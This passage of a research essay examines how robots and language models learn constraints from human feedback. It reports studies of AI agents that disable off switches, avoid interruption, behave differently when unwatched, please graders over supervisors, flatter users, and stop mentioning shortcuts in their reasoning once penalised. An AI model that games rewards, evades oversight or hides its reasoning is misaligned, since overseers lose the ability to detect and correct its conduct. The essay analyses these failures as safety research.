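| Before either correction | Someone on the bridge → don't push | None |
| After "rescue, because someone is drowning" | Someone on the bridge → don't push; someone drowning → rescue | None |
| After the same words in the conflict | The same two rules | Rescue outranks don't push |

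The same sentence taught the robot a duty in one situation and a priority in another, depending on what it had been doing. This can go wrong. If somebody had been on the bridge, well out of the robot's way, when it ignored the first drowning person, "don't push" would have been among the rules it was acting on, and the update would have immediately ranked rescue above that rule. The robot would have learned that it may push people into a river on the way to a rescue, when the judge meant only "go and help him".

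The ranking also depends on how the judge describes the duties. In the 2024 proposal, the robot has a duty to wait when someone is on the bridge. Most people would agree that rescuing someone outranks waiting, but fewer would agree that it outranks the duty not to push someone else into the water, even though the robot makes the same move under either description.

### Rewards still teach the skills

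Dargasz sorts a robot's duties into goals and constraints and gives each kind its own module. A duty to rescue is a goal, but it doesn't specify how to reach anyone, so when the robot infers that duty, a neural network trained for rescues takes over steering. When the robot infers only a duty not to push, which is a constraint, the delivery network keeps steering, and a filter blocks any move that a third network rates as too likely to push somebody.

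All three networks learned from numerical rewards. The rescue network earned its reward only when the last person was out of the water. Dargasz did this because a reward for each rescue would probably have taught the robot to push people in so it could pull them out again. The learner that crowds patients to earn praise for backing off exploits its reward in a similar way. Even when reasons determine which duty applies, a badly designed reward could still make the robot carry it out badly.

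The judge gave feedback during only 100 runs, while the delivery and rescue networks each needed 3,000 practice runs and the filter's network needed 30,000 one-step trials.

### The judge was a program

The judge that gave feedback in these experiments was a program with fixed rules, not a person. It taught the robot to put rescue first. Dargasz considers that priority sound, assuming the judge doesn't know how long a person can stay afloat or how likely a collision is to push someone into the water.

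The robot learned both rules and which took priority. In 1,000 test runs on a small grid, it made every delivery. Someone was in the water in 631 of the runs, and the robot rescued them every time. It also pushed people off the bridge 44 times, always when the two duties conflicted, which its ranking allowed.

For comparison, Dargasz trained an agent by *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, which scores several aims separately and lets the agent trade them off. Using a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, she combined the scores as

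$$r_{\text{delivery}}+w\,(r_{\text{push}}+r_{\text{rescue}})$$

where a push scores −1. The method looks for the smallest weight w at which the best policy overall is also the best one morally. The demanding case is a robot that is one step from its delivery point and has to turn back for a drowning person, since w must be large enough to make turning back worthwhile.

This agent also made every delivery. It rescued people in all 874 runs in which anyone was in the water, and it pushed nobody. It had learned from experience that a drowning person could survive one more step, so it waited for the bridge to clear before rescuing them. It had also learned where the person on the shore always fell in, and it went there in advance. Its runs therefore included more rescues than those of the reason-based robot, which often finished its delivery before anybody fell.

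Dargasz calls this overfitting, since the agent relied on quirks of one small simulation that wouldn't hold elsewhere. That is a fair criticism of waiting where someone is going to fall, but it is less convincing about the bridge. A sensible rescuer would check whether there is time to wait, and the reason-based robot had no way to do that.

The comparison also can't show whether reasons teach more than a trainer's punishments, because the multi-objective agent had no trainer, only moral rewards that a designer set in advance. In a direct test, one judge would give some robots reasons and others only a "bad" signal for the same mistakes, then count each group's violations in new situations.

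### Moving the people

The changed environments come closer to testing generalisation. In one pair, Dargasz put the spot where people fall into the water on the shore for training and on a bridge for the test. In another, someone stood permanently on the left-hand bridge during training and on the right-hand one in the test. Both agents faced the new layouts without retraining.

| 1,000 test runs | Reason-based agent | Multi-objective agent |
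|---|---|---|
| Original danger spot | 536 rescues in 537 runs with someone in the water; 17 pushes | 877 in 877; no pushes |
| Danger spot moved | 99 in 396; no pushes | 61 in 791; 7 pushes |
| Left bridge blocked, as in training | 1,000 deliveries; no pushes | 1,000 deliveries; no pushes |
| Right bridge blocked instead | 1,000 deliveries; 438 pushes | 477 deliveries; 195 pushes |

The reason-based robot's rules were correct in every layout, but its networks failed when the layout changed. When the danger spot moved, the robot still inferred that it had to rescue the person, but its rescue network steered it to the old spot. When the person moved to the other bridge, the filter's network didn't recognise the danger, so the robot pushed people off 438 times without registering a conflict between its duties. That was more than twice as many as the agent with no rules pushed.

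The modular design made repairs easier. With a new rescue network, trained for 7,000 runs, the robot's rescues at the new danger spot rose from 99 to 417, and nothing else needed to change. The multi-objective agent had to be retrained from scratch for 30,000 runs with a new weight. But the bridge was harder to repair. Retraining only the filter's network stopped the pushing, but deliveries fell to 586 because the delivery network kept steering the robot toward a bridge it could no longer use, and the robot often wandered into the water. Everything worked again once Dargasz retrained the delivery network with the new filter switched on, which fits Neufeld's finding that a robot should take the prohibition into account when planning its route. Repairs like these also depend on working out which module is at fault, which Dargasz acknowledges may not be easy.

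These failures may partly reflect narrow training. Dargasz notes that networks trained on many layouts could probably have coped with the changes. On a larger map with three bridges and four people, the reason-based robot made every delivery. It pushed people 40 times in 1,000 runs, again only when its duties conflicted. The method for finding the other agent's weight had not produced an answer after two hours, so the two agents were not compared on this map.

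### How far a reason carries

Giving reasons can greatly reduce the number of corrections a trainer has to make. Suppose ten facts can each give rise to a duty. A learner that memorised verdicts might need a correction for each of the 1,024 combinations of those facts. A reason-based learner needs at most 10 corrections to learn the rules and 45 to rank every pair of them. After those 55 corrections, it can handle combinations that the judge has never seen.

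The advantage of teaching with reasons depends on each fact counting the same way in every combination of facts, and some facts don't. Suppose a nurse teaches a hospital robot to pull people out of the water and gives as the reason that they are in the water. The rule works at the ornamental pond, but in the physiotherapy pool the robot would pull out patients in the middle of their exercises. The nurse should have given drowning as the reason, and the robot would then have to tell drowning from swimming.

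In the bridge experiments, the simulation supplied the facts "someone is on the bridge" and "someone is drowning" as ready-made labels, so the robot never had to recognise them itself. The judge could only give one of those labels as a reason. A camera and a current vision model could probably supply similar labels. Other facts that matter on a ward are harder to detect, such as whether a patient has consented or feels humiliated. If the nurse says "stop, because you're frightening her" and the robot has no label for fear, it can't store the nurse's reason as a rule.

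A more general reason also covers more cases. Dargasz suggests giving the agent background knowledge that people and animals are both living beings. A rule about living beings that are drowning would then cover a dog that nobody had mentioned, and separate rules for people and animals would let the judge give people priority. She has not tested this, and her simulations included no animals.

### When the judge and the robot disagree

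The method also needs a consistent judge. Suppose that on Monday the judge ranks rescue above not pushing, and on Friday she reverses the order. The update adds rankings but cannot withdraw them, so each rule would end up above the other. In the next conflict, each would defeat the other and the robot could settle on neither. A judge who changes her mind after an accident, as a good trainer should, would need a way to delete the old ranking.

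Even the perfectly consistent judge in the experiments kept objecting to a robot that had the same rules as the judge. The judge expected the robot to stay off the bridge while anybody was on it, but the robot had learned only to avoid collisions, because its reward penalised nothing else. The judge also expected the robot to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but the robot went to whoever was nearest. In one case the robot pushed somebody in on its way to a rescue, then saved that person before the one it had set out to help.

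The robot disregarded these objections because it already had the rules they referred to. The judge could tell it what its duty was and why, but couldn't tell it that it was doing the duty badly. This would frustrate a nurse, who might say "give her space, because she's unsteady" ten times to a robot that already has the rule but treats ten centimetres as enough. Dargasz proposes learning the reward from the judge's feedback as well, which would bring back the difficulties of interpreting evaluative feedback.

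### Odds and consequences

Dargasz also tested the robot, without further training, in a setting where a collision had a 50% chance of pushing the other person in. Each run began with the conflict at the bridge.

| Risk of drowning at each step | Successful rescues in 1,000 runs | People pushed in |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 761 | 456 |
| 11% | 719 | 458 |
| 30% | 413 | 450 |

The robot rushed ahead every time because its rules don't take probabilities into account. Dargasz sees this as an advantage, because a robot with a fixed ranking won't change its behaviour over a difference in risk that hardly matters morally. An agent that maximises expected reward might switch from waiting to rushing when the risk goes from 10% to 11%.

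But a robot that has learned only "rescue outranks don't push" can't respond to changes that do matter. Suppose the bridge clears after one step, as it did in the version without chance. At a 10% risk, waiting would lower the drowning person's chance of rescue from about 76% to 68%, while rushing puts a second person in the river 46% of the time. Many people would wait, but the robot can't compare these figures. Dargasz argues that the robot's conduct is no less justifiable when it makes fewer rescues at higher risk, because its reasons haven't changed. That defence works for a judge who didn't know the odds, but not for one who has seen the results and leaves the ranking alone. Dargasz accepts that such results might lead the judge to reconsider, and she treats the robot's inability to weigh outcomes as a limitation.

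The robot is just as rigid when weighing its task against a moral duty. In another layout, a person was stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The robot could have taken a slightly longer route and delivered its package on the way to help. Both it and the multi-objective agent took the shortest route to the person instead, because their designs put any moral duty ahead of the delivery.

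To remedy this, Dargasz suggests splitting the duty to rescue in two. "Rescue people before they drown" would outrank the duty not to push people, but "rescue people as quickly as possible" would not. The robot could then wait at the bridge whenever that left enough time for the rescue.

She also proposes letting expected outcomes decide the ranking, which Horty's logic allows because a rule's conclusion can itself be a priority. The robot would put "don't push" first whenever

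$$\max_{a\in A_{\text{safe}}}\ \mathbb{E}\,[R_{\text{rescue}}\mid s,a]>\tau$$

and put rescue first otherwise. A with the subscript "safe" is the set of moves that push nobody, the expectation is how well the rescue should go after move a, and τ (tau) is a threshold. If the measure is simply the chance of success and the threshold is 60%, the robot would wait when the risk of drowning is 10% a step, since waiting still leaves a 68% chance. At 30% a step, waiting would leave only 29%, so it would rush.

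Somebody has to choose the 60% threshold. Dargasz argues that this is a moral decision, so the robot should learn the number from the judge's feedback rather than have the programmer set it. Nobody has yet shown how a judge would teach a number by giving reasons. The threshold also brings back the abrupt switch that a fixed ranking avoids, since a tiny change in the odds could flip the robot from waiting to rushing. The rule is readable, though, so the judge could at least find the number and change it.

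## Does the system learn the constraint or learn to satisfy the trainer?

The nurse can only respond to what she sees, whether she simply punishes the robot or gives it a reason. Every time she has punished a shove, the robot had crowded a patient and she had seen it happen. Her punishments therefore fit "do not crowd patients" and "do not be seen crowding patients" equally well. A robot that follows the second rule will satisfy her for as long as she is watching.

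Moving the robot to another ward clears up the confusion between patients and walking frames, but it won't clear up this one, because the nurse there can't punish a shove she doesn't see either. The evidence may even support the wrong rule. If the robot shoves six patients at night and nobody objects, a learner that treats silence as approval will conclude that shoving is acceptable at night.

A robot that adds up its rewards and punishments has a further reason to follow the wrong rule. Suppose a shove gains 1 point by saving time, a punishment costs 10, and the nurse notices one shove in five. On average a shove earns

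$$1-0.2\times 10=-1$$

and waiting earns 0, so the robot waits. If some way of shoving escapes her notice more often, so that she catches only one in twenty, the sum becomes

$$1-0.05\times 10=+0.5$$

and the robot shoves. Nobody has to program it to hide anything. Trial and error favours whichever version of an act costs least, just as it led the Road Runner agent to the corner where its Blocker failed.

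The nurse could make shoving a loss again at a detection rate of one in twenty by raising the punishment above 20 points. But even with a punishment of 100, a robot that gets its detection rate below 1% still gains from shoving, and each reduction in detection now lowers its expected punishment by ten times as much as before. Replacing the penalty with a filter doesn't solve the problem either, because a filter that has learned to forbid "shoving while the nurse is present" will let the robot shove when she leaves.

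### The absent supervisor

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built this problem into a small maze. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. A shortcut crosses a yellow tile. A supervisor is present in half of the runs, chosen at random, and the agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile only in those runs. The agent can observe whether the supervisor is present. The researchers also keep a score that the agent never receives, which subtracts 30 points for the tile in every run. They compare the problem to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test.

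*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the totals for each route.

| Route | Reward when watched | Reward when unwatched | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 17 | 47 | 17 |
| Detour | 41 | 41 | 41 |

An agent that maximises reward will take the detour when watched and the shortcut otherwise, averaging 44 points of reward but only 29 on the hidden score. An agent that always takes the detour gets 41 on both. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that judging an agent by a score it cannot observe may seem unfair, but they expect real systems to face the same situation. The hospital robot faces it because it receives no feedback on the shoves the nurse misses.

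Whether the system learns the constraint or learns to satisfy the trainer depends largely on whether unwatched acts enter the training data as "no punishment" or are left out. Frye and Feige's learner got no signal from unwatched acts, and in 96 of 100 trials its policy stayed optimal after the trainer left. This result should hold only if the learner observes much the same things whether or not the trainer is present.

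### When a stop becomes part of the task

A robot can learn to avoid a person who presses its stop button, even if she attaches no punishment to it, because being stopped loses the robot time. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. The second job is more important, so the robot should go out. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. A trip outdoors then earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in. Deleting the interrupted runs from its training data is likely to introduce another bias.

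They call an agent *safely interruptible* if its policy approaches the one that would be best without interruptions, however often people have interrupted it. They first treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment. Early in training, interruptions must also sometimes fail to take effect, or the agent might never explore what lies beyond the point where it is interrupted.

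Some common algorithms meet this definition and others don't. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep an estimate Q of how well each act turns out. After an act earns r and leads to a new situation s′, they move the estimate towards

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Q-learning:}&\quad r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\\ \text{Sarsa:}&\quad r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})\end{aligned}$$

Q-learning uses the best act available in the new situation, while Sarsa uses the act the robot performs next, even if the nurse forced it.

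The numbers in Orseau and Armstrong's proof can be applied to a hospital robot choosing between two corridors. Each step in the direct corridor earns 1 point, but the nurse may interrupt by forcing a move that earns nothing. Each step in a quieter corridor earns 0.9, and nobody interrupts there. With a discount of 0.5, the direct corridor is worth 2 without interruptions and the quiet one 1.8. If the nurse interrupts at least half the time, the direct corridor is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa then learns to use the quiet corridor, while Q-learning still prefers the direct one. Orseau and Armstrong repaired Sarsa by replacing the forced move in its formula with one drawn from the robot's own policy.

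Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to other methods.

| What the method learns from | Example | Response to overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward of whole runs | Evolution strategies | Can learn to avoid situations where they happen, and to choose acts that don't trigger them |
| The act actually performed next | Sarsa | Can learn to avoid situations where they happen |
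| The act its own policy would choose next | Repaired Sarsa | Ignores them |
| The best available next act | Q-learning | Ignores them |

Earlier work had explained whether a method ignores overrides by distinguishing *on-policy* methods, which learn the value of the policy they are following, from *off-policy* methods, which can learn about a different one. Both versions of Sarsa are on-policy, so this distinction cannot explain the difference between them. Ignoring overrides also has a drawback, because the same methods won't learn to avoid damage that makes the robot's actions go wrong.

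Leike and colleagues tested two algorithms in a maze with an off switch. The switch is a tile on the agent's path that, half the time, traps the agent until the run ends, which can take 100 steps. Pressing a button disables the switch but adds four steps to the route. An agent that doesn't press the button scores either 42 or about −100, an average of −29, while one that presses it scores 38 every time. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to disable the switch, while Rainbow, which descends from Q-learning, ignored the interruptions.

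A robot that ignores interruptions gives the nurse only half of what she needs to teach it ethics. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the task reward is already correct, so the robot has nothing to learn from a stop. But the nurse stops the robot to teach it, and if it simply ignored her stops, it would approach the next patient exactly as before. Its designers could have it disregard the lost time and separately record each stop as evidence that the act was wrong. The robot would then have one less reason to avoid her, though the evidence would still come only from places she can see.

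### Language models in the same mazes

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned these mazes into text and gave them to language models without explaining the rewards or the purpose. In the absent-supervisor maze, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 points of visible reward but 13.39 on the hidden score. This is weak evidence of a "don't be seen" rule, because the models had not been told about the constraint and took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there.

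A good score can also be misleading. In the off-switch maze, a version of the Qwen3 model got a nearly perfect safety score, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect and moved straight onto it.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models on the visible reward. Before training, the models did badly on both the visible and hidden scores, with no comparable gap between them, but training produced one. In two of three runs, a model with 7 billion parameters reached about 25 points on the visible score and 10 on the hidden one. A 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 on the visible score and 25 on the hidden one, in a run that stopped before training had settled.

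They describe both as the same exploit, but the larger model's scores suggest that it behaved differently when watched, which is more worrying. If the supervisor was present half the time, as in the original maze, a policy that always took the shortcut could average only 32 points of visible reward. To reach 40 with a gap of 15, the model must have mostly avoided the tile when watched and crossed it when unwatched. More capability brought it closer to the policy that maximises reward, which depends on whether the supervisor is present.

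### Following the grader

When the trainer rewards exactly what the designer intended, a system that pleases the trainer is hard to tell apart from one that shares the intention, because the two behave identically. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing what a model believed about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work in training.

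Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If each copy does what its documents said the grader rewards, the model is trying to satisfy the grader.

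The researchers compared two stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later model kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so an ordinary honesty test could have made it look trustworthy. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please company leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified each model's target.

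This is strong evidence that reward training can produce a system whose good conduct depends on what it thinks the trainer rewards. It is weaker evidence about finished products, which also go through safety training. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is a real improvement in behaviour, but it is consistent with both rules, since a model that expects its trainer to punish cheating also has a reason to stop.

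### Approval from users

A system can also satisfy its trainers openly, by giving them what they approve of instead of what is good for them. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a late April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

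The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI initially assessed that several changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

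The update did well in most tests before its release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the fault because it measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded. The expert testers could notice it because they judged the model by a different standard. Separate judgements of harmlessness, like those in Safe RLHF, would have helped only if the judges counted flattery as a harm.

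OpenAI changed several things at once, so its account can't show how much the ratings contributed. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. That seems too strong for thumbs-down ratings, which at least help the company find failures it might otherwise miss.

### Penalties that reduce disclosure

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a trainer can watch the reasoning as well as the answers. Suppose the hospital robot kept such a record, and the nurse punished it whenever she read that it had overtaken a patient to save time. The robot could avoid the punishment by waiting behind patients, or by still overtaking them and leaving that out of its record.

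Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61% over the run. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

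If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The silent ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A trainer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the behaviour got worse.

In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop, although this was a single small run and not part of any released model. The training had lowered the chance of detection without making a violation less rewarding.

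### Checks, outcomes and unpunished reasoning

One reply, suggested by Leike and colleagues, is to inspect the agent at random, as in the panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates always feel watched. They didn't test this, but it could work in their maze. The shortcut saves 6 points but incurs a 30-point penalty when the supervisor is present, so a reward-maximising agent should take the detour if it can't predict inspections and they cover more than a fifth of its runs. The supervisor was already present in half the runs. If the agent couldn't tell which ones, the shortcut would average 32 points, compared with 41 for the detour.

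Unannounced checks deter violations, but the system may still have learned the rule "don't get caught". They also fail if the system can recognise them, and Højmark and colleagues found models that identified their experiment as a test and chose their answers accordingly. Checks can still help measure what the system has learned. The hospital could film the corridors and compare how the robot treats patients when its sensors register a nurse and when they don't. A difference would show that the robot had learned the wrong rule, but finding no difference would not prove that it had learned the right one.

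Another reply is to give feedback on outcomes that the trainer can verify, even if she didn't see the act. At the end of her shift, the nurse could ask patients whether the robot had crowded them, which would reveal shoves she didn't see. Çağatan and Zhao's results partly support this idea. In a maze where the visible reward matched the true goal, models of every size learned to get past a lake of lava. In another maze where the two matched, most of the trained models learned to walk into water, because ending a run quickly lost fewer points than wandering aimlessly.

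An easily verified outcome may be only part of what the trainer cares about. Højmark and colleagues expect programming tasks to encourage grader-pleasing because passing automatic tests is a clear target. If the nurse rewards the robot for a day without complaints, the robot could earn the reward by crowding only the patients who can't complain. Nobody has yet shown that training on verified outcomes makes a system learn the constraint itself.

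The third reply, leaving the written reasoning unpunished, has the most direct evidence, which comes from Google's comparison run. The model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is useful to anyone looking for them, but nothing suggests that it took fewer. Unpunished reasoning also doesn't reveal everything. At the start of Google's run, the model already did not mention one shortcut in nine. Højmark and colleagues also cite a monitor of the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which found signs that the model was taking a grader into account in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where it had written nothing about one.

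## What can go wrong when one person's judgement is the standard?

If the hospital robot learns exactly what the nurse thinks and acts on it whether or not she is watching, it will also repeat her mistakes. For example, if she wrongly believes that patients don't mind a robot brushing past them, it will brush past all of them, and no test based on her verdicts will reveal a fault.

### Mistakes and fatigue

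The researchers who supervised the Atari agents made damaging labelling errors within a few hours. People can get worse at labelling over a longer job. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language, labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random labelling would produce. Two of the three also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, which suggests that they had stopped considering each tweet.

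Working faster doesn't seem to explain the decline in agreement, because the three students sped up most while agreement was still high. The later batches overlapped with university deadlines, and the students spread their work over more days. They were judging tone, not ethics, and falling agreement doesn't show whose labels got worse. But a nurse working alone has no one to compare her judgements with, so any decline in them would be harder to detect.

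### The same case on another day

A rested trainer may also contradict herself. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 such choices, and six of them came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated choice changed about 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, which used dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, an average of 14% of participants had moved from one side of the rating scale to the other after six to eight days.

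A robot that turns every objection into a permanent constraint makes this worse. Suppose the nurse objects to a borderline act 20% of the time, depending on her mood. After ten occasions, the chance that she has objected at least once is

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89$$

so the robot will probably end up with a lasting ban on an act that she usually accepts.

Averaging her answers would reduce this noise, but if she had really changed her mind, it would also mix her old view with her new one. Keswani and colleagues found that some people used fewer facts in their decisions over time, while others seemed to vary at random. They argue that whether a system should follow the earlier answer, the later one or neither depends on why the person changed. A record of button presses doesn't include the reason, but the robot could at least show the nurse both cases and ask her what the difference was.

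### Prejudice and narrow experience

A person's judgements can be consistent and still be prejudiced. A nurse who thinks drunk patients deserve less consideration may let the robot crowd them every time, and the robot will learn this as reliably as any other rule. The kidney study described patients partly by their past drinking, obesity and violent crimes, because people had considered these facts morally relevant. A system that copies those judgements will apply them to every patient, including patients who would consider them prejudices.

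Documented cases of one trainer passing on a prejudice are hard to find. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) cites Google Photos, which labelled photos of Black people as gorillas in 2015. The paper describes the software as having learned from its users how to label photos, but doesn't trace this label to anything a user did. Too few varied examples could produce the same insult without anyone intending it. Similarly, a nurse who has only worked with adults may see nothing wrong with how the robot drives around a toddler.

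### Harms the trainer cannot see

Some harms happen where the trainer can't see them. The robot's wheels may wake patients behind closed doors while the nurse in the corridor, unaware of this, approves of its quick, tidy route. People who liked GPT-4o's flattering replies in 2025 were in a similar position, because they couldn't tell from a pleasant reply what decisions it would encourage.

Other harms are in plain view but so rare that people miss them. Untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Miss rates are as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of bags as when they appeared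 in half. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most such misses to drifting attention.

This means that the better the robot behaves as the nurse trains it, the more likely she is to miss its next violation. In the robot-arm study by Wang and colleagues, supervisors instead missed fewer failures by the competent robot. But that robot still failed in a quarter of its attempts, which is far too often to test what happens when failures become rare.

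### What Tay learned

Trainers can also teach the wrong thing on purpose. The usual example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and shut down within 24 hours because it was posting racist, sexist and anti-Semitic messages. The public evidence that users taught Tay to be racist is weaker than the popular story suggests.

Users got Tay to post offensive text. Walker (2016) reports that anyone could tell it "repeat after me" and it would post whatever came next. Wikipedia's article *Tay (chatbot)* notes that it isn't publicly known whether this ability was built in or learned. If Tay only repeated what users typed, they didn't teach it anything.

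There are also reasons to think that Tay learned from its users. One of its developers said that it got smarter the more people talked to it, and Ingram (2016) quotes Microsoft's explanation that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". PromptRiskDB, which carries an unofficial copy of a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, goes further and states that users skewed Tay's training data. However, there is no clear public evidence that Tay later repeated phrases from users in its conversations with other people. Tay gave some offensive replies without the "repeat" command, but these may not have come from that day's users. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* reports that Microsoft had first built Tay from anonymised public data and material by comedians.

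Tay is therefore good evidence that hostile users can make a public system behave terribly within a day, but not that they can change its values. Whether or not its values changed, Miller and colleagues point out that Tay had no means of judging the credibility of the people talking to it. A robot that accepts feedback from whoever holds the button has the same weakness, so a bored visitor could praise it every time it frightened somebody.

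### What the methods assume about trainers

Most of the methods for learning constraints set these problems aside. STAR, the Tetris framework, assumes that a team has one consistent view of its norms. Alkoby and colleagues add that the agent doesn't judge those norms, so it would learn cruel ones as readily as kind ones. They also exclude acts that can cause real harm, which they think should be forbidden entirely, for example by law. Handling such acts separately is sensible, but it means their experiment provides no evidence on whether a trainer can safely teach a robot not to injure people.

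Baum and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may be inconsistent and leave the problem to future research. Experiments with programmed judges are easier to interpret, but they measure success only with trainers that don't get tired, change their minds or lie.

### Using three trainers

An obvious remedy for one person's mistakes is to ask more people. Suppose three nurses judge every act, and each independently gets it wrong 10% of the time. The chance that a majority is wrong is

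$$3(0.1)^2(0.9)+(0.1)^3=0.028$$

A hospital could instead let any single objection create a constraint, or require all three to object.

| Rule for forbidding an act | Violations missed | Acceptable acts forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| One nurse decides | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three object | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Any of three objects | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| All three object | 27.1% | 0.1% |

The best rule depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how common violations are. If one shove is as bad as 50 needless waits, letting any one nurse forbid an act is better than a majority vote only if more than about 15% of the acts they judge are violations. Below that, the extra false prohibitions do more harm than the missed shoves. For an act that could kill somebody, the ratio would be much higher than 50, so a single objection should be enough.

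These figures assume that the nurses make their mistakes independently. If all three believe that confused patients don't notice being crowded, none of them will object, and every rule in the table will miss every such violation. Even a partly shared bias raises the miss rates considerably. Suppose each nurse still misses 10% of violations, but all three miss the same violations half the time. The majority rule then misses 5.8% instead of 2.8%, and the any-objection rule misses 5.0% instead of 0.1%. Adding a hundred more nurses with the same blind spot would not bring either figure below 5%.

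Rarity can act like a shared bias by making everyone less alert at once. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which searching in pairs did not help people detect rare targets. Extra trainers are most useful when they differ in what they tend to overlook, so a physiotherapist, a porter and a former patient would probably make a better panel than three nurses from the same ward.

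### Learning limits from a crowd

People who want different things may still agree on what is dangerous. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to extract that agreement from comparisons made for other purposes. They assume that each person scores a run by her own goals, minus a shared penalty for every unsafe act. Suppose a run has ten steps and each person's own goals add or subtract at most 1 point per step. Two runs can then differ by at most 20 points on those goals. If the penalty is above 20, everyone prefers any safe run to any unsafe one, whatever their own goals.

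A single reward model trained on enough of these comparisons will learn to rank safe runs above unsafe ones, but it will also learn the preferences of whoever gives the most feedback. If nurses who want a slow robot give ten times as much feedback as the others, the model will reward slowness as well as safety. Lin and Brown prove that once one group's share of the data passes a certain threshold, the model's ranking matches that group's exactly.

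Their remedy is to learn a set of behaviours, or "skills", that different people would approve of, and have the robot do new tasks only by combining those skills. They tested this on six simulated robot tasks.

| What the robot learned from | Task reward (1 = true safety rule known) | Safety cost (1 = no safety signal) |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus one model of everyone's preferences | 0.82 | 0.05 |
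| Skills, two versions | 0.92–0.93 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Task reward plus preferences about safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |

The skills kept the robot nearly as safe as separate safety judgements did, and they performed much better than the single model when one group supplied most of the data. Separate safety judgements (the last row) still did best, which is another reason to give trainers a separate button for unacceptable acts where possible.

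Lin and Brown generated all the preferences by computer. Their method assumes that the crowd shares a safety standard and reports it without error. When they flipped some of the answers at random, violations rose. The method also can't distinguish a shared principle from a shared prejudice, since both look like agreement.

### Voting on what to forbid

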